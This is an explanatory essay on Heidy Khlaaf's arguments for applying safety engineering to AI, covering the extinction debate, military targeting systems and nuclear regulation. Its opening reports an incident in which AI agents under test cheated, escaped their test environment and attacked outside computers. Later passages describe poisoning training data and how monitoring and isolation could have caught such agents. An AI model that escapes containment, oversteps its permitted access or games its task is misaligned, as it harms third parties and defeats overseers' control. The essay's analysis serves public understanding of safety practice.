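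Experts quoted by Stokel-Walker disagreed about this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even if the models had no malicious goals.

The incident counts against Khlaaf and West's charge whether or not the agents had any intent. Agents that attack a stranger's computers to finish a task are a hazard in Khlaaf's own sense, and that risk is no longer "speculative" because it has now been documented.

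The incident also supports Khlaaf's case for ordinary engineering. The use was well defined, and an escape to the internet was a foreseeable hazard. There had also been warnings. According to an OpenAI technical report, agents had communicated through an internal system in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard.

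Khlaaf's claim that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, which routine patching would not have fixed. Full isolation could still have stopped them, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. But Saxe also pointed out that such tests had been normal for years. The models had since become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. Developers need capability tests to know when models are near that point.

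Khlaaf said cybersecurity experts were the least alarmed by the break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* partly supports her, since it finds that the lasting lessons are old and only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), from the security blog Schneier on Security, expresses more concern and describes the models as increasingly able to behave in unanticipated ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists the break-in as evidence of a loss of control.

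### The dispute over extinction

After the break-in, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Khlaaf replied in the September interview that METR had drawn large conclusions from the agents' messages and written reasoning, without the system logs. She compared AI to nuclear power and argued that an AI catastrophe would come from negligence, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor ran out of control without being intelligent.

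Khlaaf made a related argument in *WIRED* in November 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to established risk assessment methods.

One of Khlaaf's two objections to talk of extinction concerns motive. She thinks it suits OpenAI when people see its models as autonomous and unstoppable, because the company then looks powerful and escapes blame. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers this kind of charge with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that many people sincerely hold the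 fear, but a company can still benefit from it.

Her other objection concerns evidence, and the survey does not answer it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates that put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, but a source quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls such figures a "gut feeling". The second article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, systems would need to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things.

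That finding supports Khlaaf's view of current systems but doesn't settle the question for future ones. Assessors can analyze a hazard before it has caused a disaster. The Codex team listed the use of its model to build weapons as a hazard and rated the probability low, without waiting for a case. An assessor could treat extinction the same way, as a hazard with the highest severity and a poorly known probability, and then ask what evidence would change the rating. Khlaaf's method also relies on judgments of probability, but she ties them to particular uses and controls, which makes them easier to check.

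People who fear extinction from AI can also demand rigour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, has warned of extinction for many years. Two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, many of which nobody can yet justify well. They wanted regulators to halt development where the defence was inadequate. Khlaaf said in September that she had never seen AI companies or AI safety groups propose regulation as strict as that for nuclear power, but Barnett and Thiergart's proposal comes close because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

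### Government institutes and summits

Khlaaf led evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), but she and West now criticise it for relying on capability evaluations instead of starting from traditional safety practice. The institute's findings on cheating are useful warnings about models in general, but they do not establish that any particular product is acceptably safe.

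Khlaaf and West also think the way AI researchers use the word "safety" is politically harmful. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that building things such as "reliable power plants" would win the AI future, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not. Khlaaf and West respond that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They blame the focus on alignment and speculative capabilities for separating the word "safety" from safety engineering.

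In the September interview, Khlaaf responded to Bill Gates's proposal for international inspections of AI labs, modelled on those of nuclear plants. She thought inspections could work, but not if they resembled the voluntary audits that labs now arrange. She wanted governments to require audits, as they do in aviation and finance. The company would not choose the auditors or share sources of funding with them. The auditors would see all the information they needed and examine the company's practices as well as its models.

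## Acceptable risk in military and nuclear uses

Khlaaf wants AI companies to show that their systems stay below a limit on risk. She and West take their view of who should set that limit from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk in nuclear power.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Starr described two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day of a person's disability harms society more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a societal scale, every day counts the same, so the two cases are equally bad. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations favoured the societal scale, while democracies used a mixture. Engineers now use the terms differently. They define individual risk as one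 person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk as the chance of an event that kills many people.

Starr also thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and let others decide whether to accept them. Khlaaf and West infer that AI developers may estimate how often their systems will hurt people, but that legislatures, courts and civil society should set the limit. No measurement can prove this conclusion, because it depends on the view that people exposed to a danger should have a say in it.

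Experts, including Starr himself, have nevertheless proposed limits. Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) suggested an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk people accept in everyday life. In a town of 50,000, that would mean up to five deaths a year. He wanted designers to aim far below the bound because their estimates were uncertain, and he wanted people living near a plant to receive benefits in compensation.

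The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relied on experts. Its predecessor licensed reactors without directly asking how safe was safe enough, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). In 1980 the commission's advisory committee drafted the first trial goals, although the report describes setting such criteria as mainly a social and political task. The committee proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount would kill 10 to 200 people. It also gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once.

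Measuring a risk and accepting it were therefore less clearly separate than Khlaaf and West suggest. But the committee was advising a public regulator, which made the final decision in 1986, whereas no such regulator oversees an AI company that sets its own limit.

### The arms-race argument

Supporters of rapid military adoption argue that AI will give armed forces a decisive advantage, that China will gain it if the United States delays, and that lengthy safety assessments cause delay. On this view, some extra accidents are acceptable if the alternative is falling behind.

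Speed is the best evidence for the advantage. Newcastle University (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI tools used in the war against Iran can do in seconds work that took hours or days. It also cites a Georgetown University investigation that found AI helped one US Army corps cut an intelligence team from 2,000 people to 20.

Khlaaf and West reply that speed and broad capability do not show that a system is fit for war. A nuclear test shows what a bomb can do, whereas AI is a support function whose military value is hard to verify. They add that an unreliable or easily hacked system could disadvantage the country that adopts it. They also note that the United States developed its methods for limiting nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that Starr, who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, supported its use.

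The Cold War example shows that a country can set limits on risk while competing with a rival. But Starr's limits were for civilian power plants, where delay did not give an enemy an advantage. The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, is a closer precedent because it covers weapons and requires someone in authority to accept the remaining risk. That person could count delay as a danger, but would need evidence that the system works.

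### Personal data and commercial models

Much of the US debate on AI and national security has focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus has drawn attention away from intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), where armed forces already use AI and civilians already die.

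Khlaaf and colleagues start their argument with training data. Companies train commercial models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Information that helps an advertiser can also help an army identify and watch people. Attackers can extract some of it by querying a model, even if the company keeps the model's weights secret. The researchers know of no reliable way to prevent this, and conclude that restricting access to the weights will not stop an adversary from using commercial models for surveillance and targeting.

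The evidence that models leak training data is stronger than the evidence that leaked data helps anyone choose targets. An army needs to know where a person is now, but a model's training data may be months or years old. An adversary might do better to buy current data from a broker, which is one reason Khlaaf and colleagues want to restrict that trade as well.

They also argue that commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. Someone could plant misleading material on websites that a developer will later use for training, or bribe a worker who rates the model's answers. A military system built on the model could then have the same flaws. Armed forces normally require a record of where every part of a system came from (traceability), which developers of commercial models cannot fully provide.

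Khlaaf and colleagues ask policymakers to:

- address personal information in training data as a national security risk, including by removing it;
- require traceability for every military AI system;
- find out whether armed forces can build accurate models without commercial ones;
- extend restrictions on the flow of personal data to the models trained on it;
- limit governments' use of purchased data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

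They acknowledge that models built only for military use would still make mistakes and could leak data. Removing personal information would also be difficult, since even an archive of old newspapers contains a lot of it.

### Computing power and weapons risks

*Mind the Gap* also criticises rules that use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need oversight. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no model had reached the general threshold and that developers could match the performance of large models with far less computation.

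Later evidence supports them on the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later (10²⁶ / 6²).

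Khlaaf and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that such thresholds "falsely correlate" computing power with capability. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, but at any given time more computing power can produce a better model.

Their description of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "hypothetical" has also become harder to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make such weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and don't prove that anyone had built one, but Khlaaf's own Codex analysis also included weapons. The case for paying more attention to ISTAR does not depend on dismissing the other risks.

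### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Khlaaf criticizes two kinds of military AI system in Gaza. Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy are Israeli targeting systems that rely on personal data and are not foundation models. Newswav's *Artificial intelligence has brought a new way of war* repeats a report by the magazine *+972* that Lavender marked suspected militants and that the Israeli military permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The military denies these reports and says it does not deliberately target civilians.

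If the report is accurate, better software would not have prevented those deaths. Even a system that identified every militant correctly would have operated under a rule that allowed up to 20 civilians to die with each one. People set that limit on acceptable risk without public deliberation.

The Israeli military has also used commercial foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, according to an Associated Press investigation that Khlaaf and West cite. They note that such models perform poorly in Arabic. In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described a case in which a model confused "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list. A human check caught the mistake, but the case doesn't show how many such errors go unnoticed.

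The interview concerned a project of the same name by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm in war. Khlaaf explained that militaries connect several AI systems, so one system's mistake can become another's input. If a chain has four independent steps and each is right 90% of the time, all four are right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Khlaaf and West also describe an Israeli program that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data and did not account for children without phones.

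Khlaaf said in the interview that the baseline accuracy of military AI was 30% to 60%, which she considered little different from indiscriminate targeting. She did not say which systems or tasks the figure covered, and a single range cannot describe both translation and recognising a tank. Even much higher accuracy may be inadequate when targets are rare. If 1,000 militants lived among 99,000 civilians and a system classified 95% of each group correctly, it would flag 950 militants and 4,950 civilians, so about 84% of the people flagged would be civilians.

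Cooper says that humans always make the final decision to strike. Khlaaf replies that people under pressure tend to accept a computer's recommendation (automation bias), so the difference between decision support and autonomous weapons can be superficial. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 civil society groups and advocates made a similar objection in June 2026 when they called for an immediate halt to AI in military "kill chains".

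It can be hard to establish whether AI contributed to a particular death. Airwars investigated a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that AI helped select targets for the strikes, but a military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had been used in specific ones. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that it was unclear whether AI played any part in the attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which she said killed 160 civilians. Neither case shows that AI caused an error, but both support her demand for traceability, because without a record of what the system recommended, nobody can investigate its part in a strike.

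### Proofs and battlefields

Khlaaf and West argue that deep neural networks, the type of model behind current AI, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". War constantly produces situations that are not in a model's training data, so they doubt that foundation models can succeed in warfare.

Taken literally, the premise is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Understanding AI* reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That month, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an Anthropic model, proved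 the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, *The Quantum Insider* reported. Neither model could have copied a proof from its training data, because none existed.

Khlaaf and West could reply that the models had trained on plenty of other mathematics, so only the particular problem was new. That would make the premise more plausible but weaker. It would show only that a model's performance may fall when conditions differ greatly from those in training, not that the model must fail in every new situation. Someone would still have to measure how much performance falls.

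Success in mathematics is also weak evidence of reliability in war. A model can try thousands of approaches to a proof, Lean can confirm the one that works, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A soldier has no program that can certify a target before a strike, may have only seconds to decide, and faces an enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

Khlaaf cites a US Air Force experiment, reported by *Defense One* in December 2021, in which an experimental program learned to recognise a missile from images taken at one angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, showing several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time. The general who disclosed the experiment said the program was 90% confident in its answers, so an operator would have had little warning that it was wrong. People often mistake the 90% for the program's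 expected accuracy. The experiment predates today's foundation models and does not measure their accuracy, but it shows why a military needs to test a system under the conditions in which it will be used.

### The labs' defence partnerships

AI companies have moved into defence despite these doubts. OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril in December 2024, and Anthropic had already partnered with the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed $200 million contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to The Kade Frequency (2026). Khlaaf said that by August 2026 the US Department of War had confirmed it was using Claude through Palantir's Maven system to help make targeting decisions.

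The companies present this work as a way to protect democratic countries. Anduril and OpenAI said their partnership would protect American and allied forces, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies must keep their lead in AI. Refusing the work would not necessarily make war safer, since armed forces could use a less careful supplier.

Khlaaf and West object that the companies influence how the military evaluates the products they sell. Commercial secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to check the results. In 2023 the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, advised against using commercial language models in operations because of their security weaknesses. The Pentagon's generative AI task force, Task Force Lima, nevertheless relied on capability evaluations, and its work led to a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf's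 complaint that talk of autonomous AI helps companies escape blame also applies to commanders, who could say that the software chose the target.

Her objection does not rule out every military use. A program that schedules aircraft repairs creates different hazards from one that recommends whom to kill, and her method would require separate assessments. The partnerships are most troubling where a company provides a targeting tool, helps decide what counts as adequate testing, and keeps the test results secret.

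### Nuclear rules and electricity for AI

In 2023 Khlaaf wrote an article for *TIME* called *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. She and West later cited it when they complained that AI developers compare their technology's dangers to nuclear ones but discard the limits on risk developed in the nuclear age. By 2025 she was defending the nuclear rules themselves.

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), nuclear safety specialist Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large conventional reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. They argue that governments are weakening safety rules to close this gap.

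One of the rules they defend is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is entirely safe. On this model, giving 10,000 people 1 millisievert each would cause as many cancers as giving 1,000 people 10 millisieverts each. The other rule is that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which resembles the general British standard for risk. ALARA applies below a fixed dose limit that plants may not exceed in normal operation.

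Guerra and Khlaaf write that the White House called both rules unscientific in a May 2025 order. The order also required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, whatever the design's safety record, and to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits. An earlier order had given the White House budget office more control over the commission. The Department of Energy has since started a programme that lets companies build test reactors without an NRC licence.

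Critics of the linear model point out that the evidence of harm below about 100 millisieverts is weak and that cells can repair some radiation damage. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that other studies suggest the model underestimates the risk, and that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model. This supports the model as a cautious default, though it does not prove that the smallest doses cause cancer. The order did not offer a tested replacement.

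Cost is another argument for faster licensing. In *Nuclear Power is Too Safe*, Devanney cites estimates that nuclear radiation standards cost between $1 million and several billion dollars per year of life saved, compared with $10 or less for measures such as vaccination. If such costs prevent a nuclear plant from replacing a coal plant, strict rules could lead to more deaths. The NRC's advisers made a similar comparison with coal in 1980.

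Guerra and Khlaaf accept that some regulators and companies may apply ALARA too cautiously, but they want to correct those cases and keep the principle. They also argue that the public accepted nuclear risks in exchange for electricity for homes and lower carbon emissions, whereas a reactor built only for a data centre exposes its neighbours to risk without giving them the power. This argument is strong on fairness but less decisive on total harm, because a data centre without a reactor might take power from the grid or burn gas.

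Guerra and Khlaaf's objection to the new decision-making process would stand even if research on low doses showed that the current radiation limits are too strict. The Departments of Defense and Energy have an interest in rapid AI development, and Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that either department has the expertise to set those limits. An independent regulator could relax a rule after reviewing the evidence, and AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* calls for restoring the commission to that role.

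AI companies also want to speed up licensing by using language models to draft the documents. Microsoft has promoted this approach, and the nuclear company Westinghouse has built its own model for it. Guerra and Khlaaf respond that the documents exist because the people responsible for a plant must understand its risks and show that they can control them. An engineer who approves a fluent draft may never do that analysis. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds that AI could introduce new kinds of failure and erode the skills of operators and regulators.

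In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the US government to ban generative AI from the whole process. This is broader than Khlaaf's usual approach, which assesses each use by its hazards. For example, a tool that finds old inspection reports for an engineer to read is less dangerous than one that writes the argument for a reactor's safety. The Department of Energy's plans seem to go further than either tool. After seeing slides describing the plans, Khlaaf told *404 Media* that they included "the elimination of human intervention" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*).
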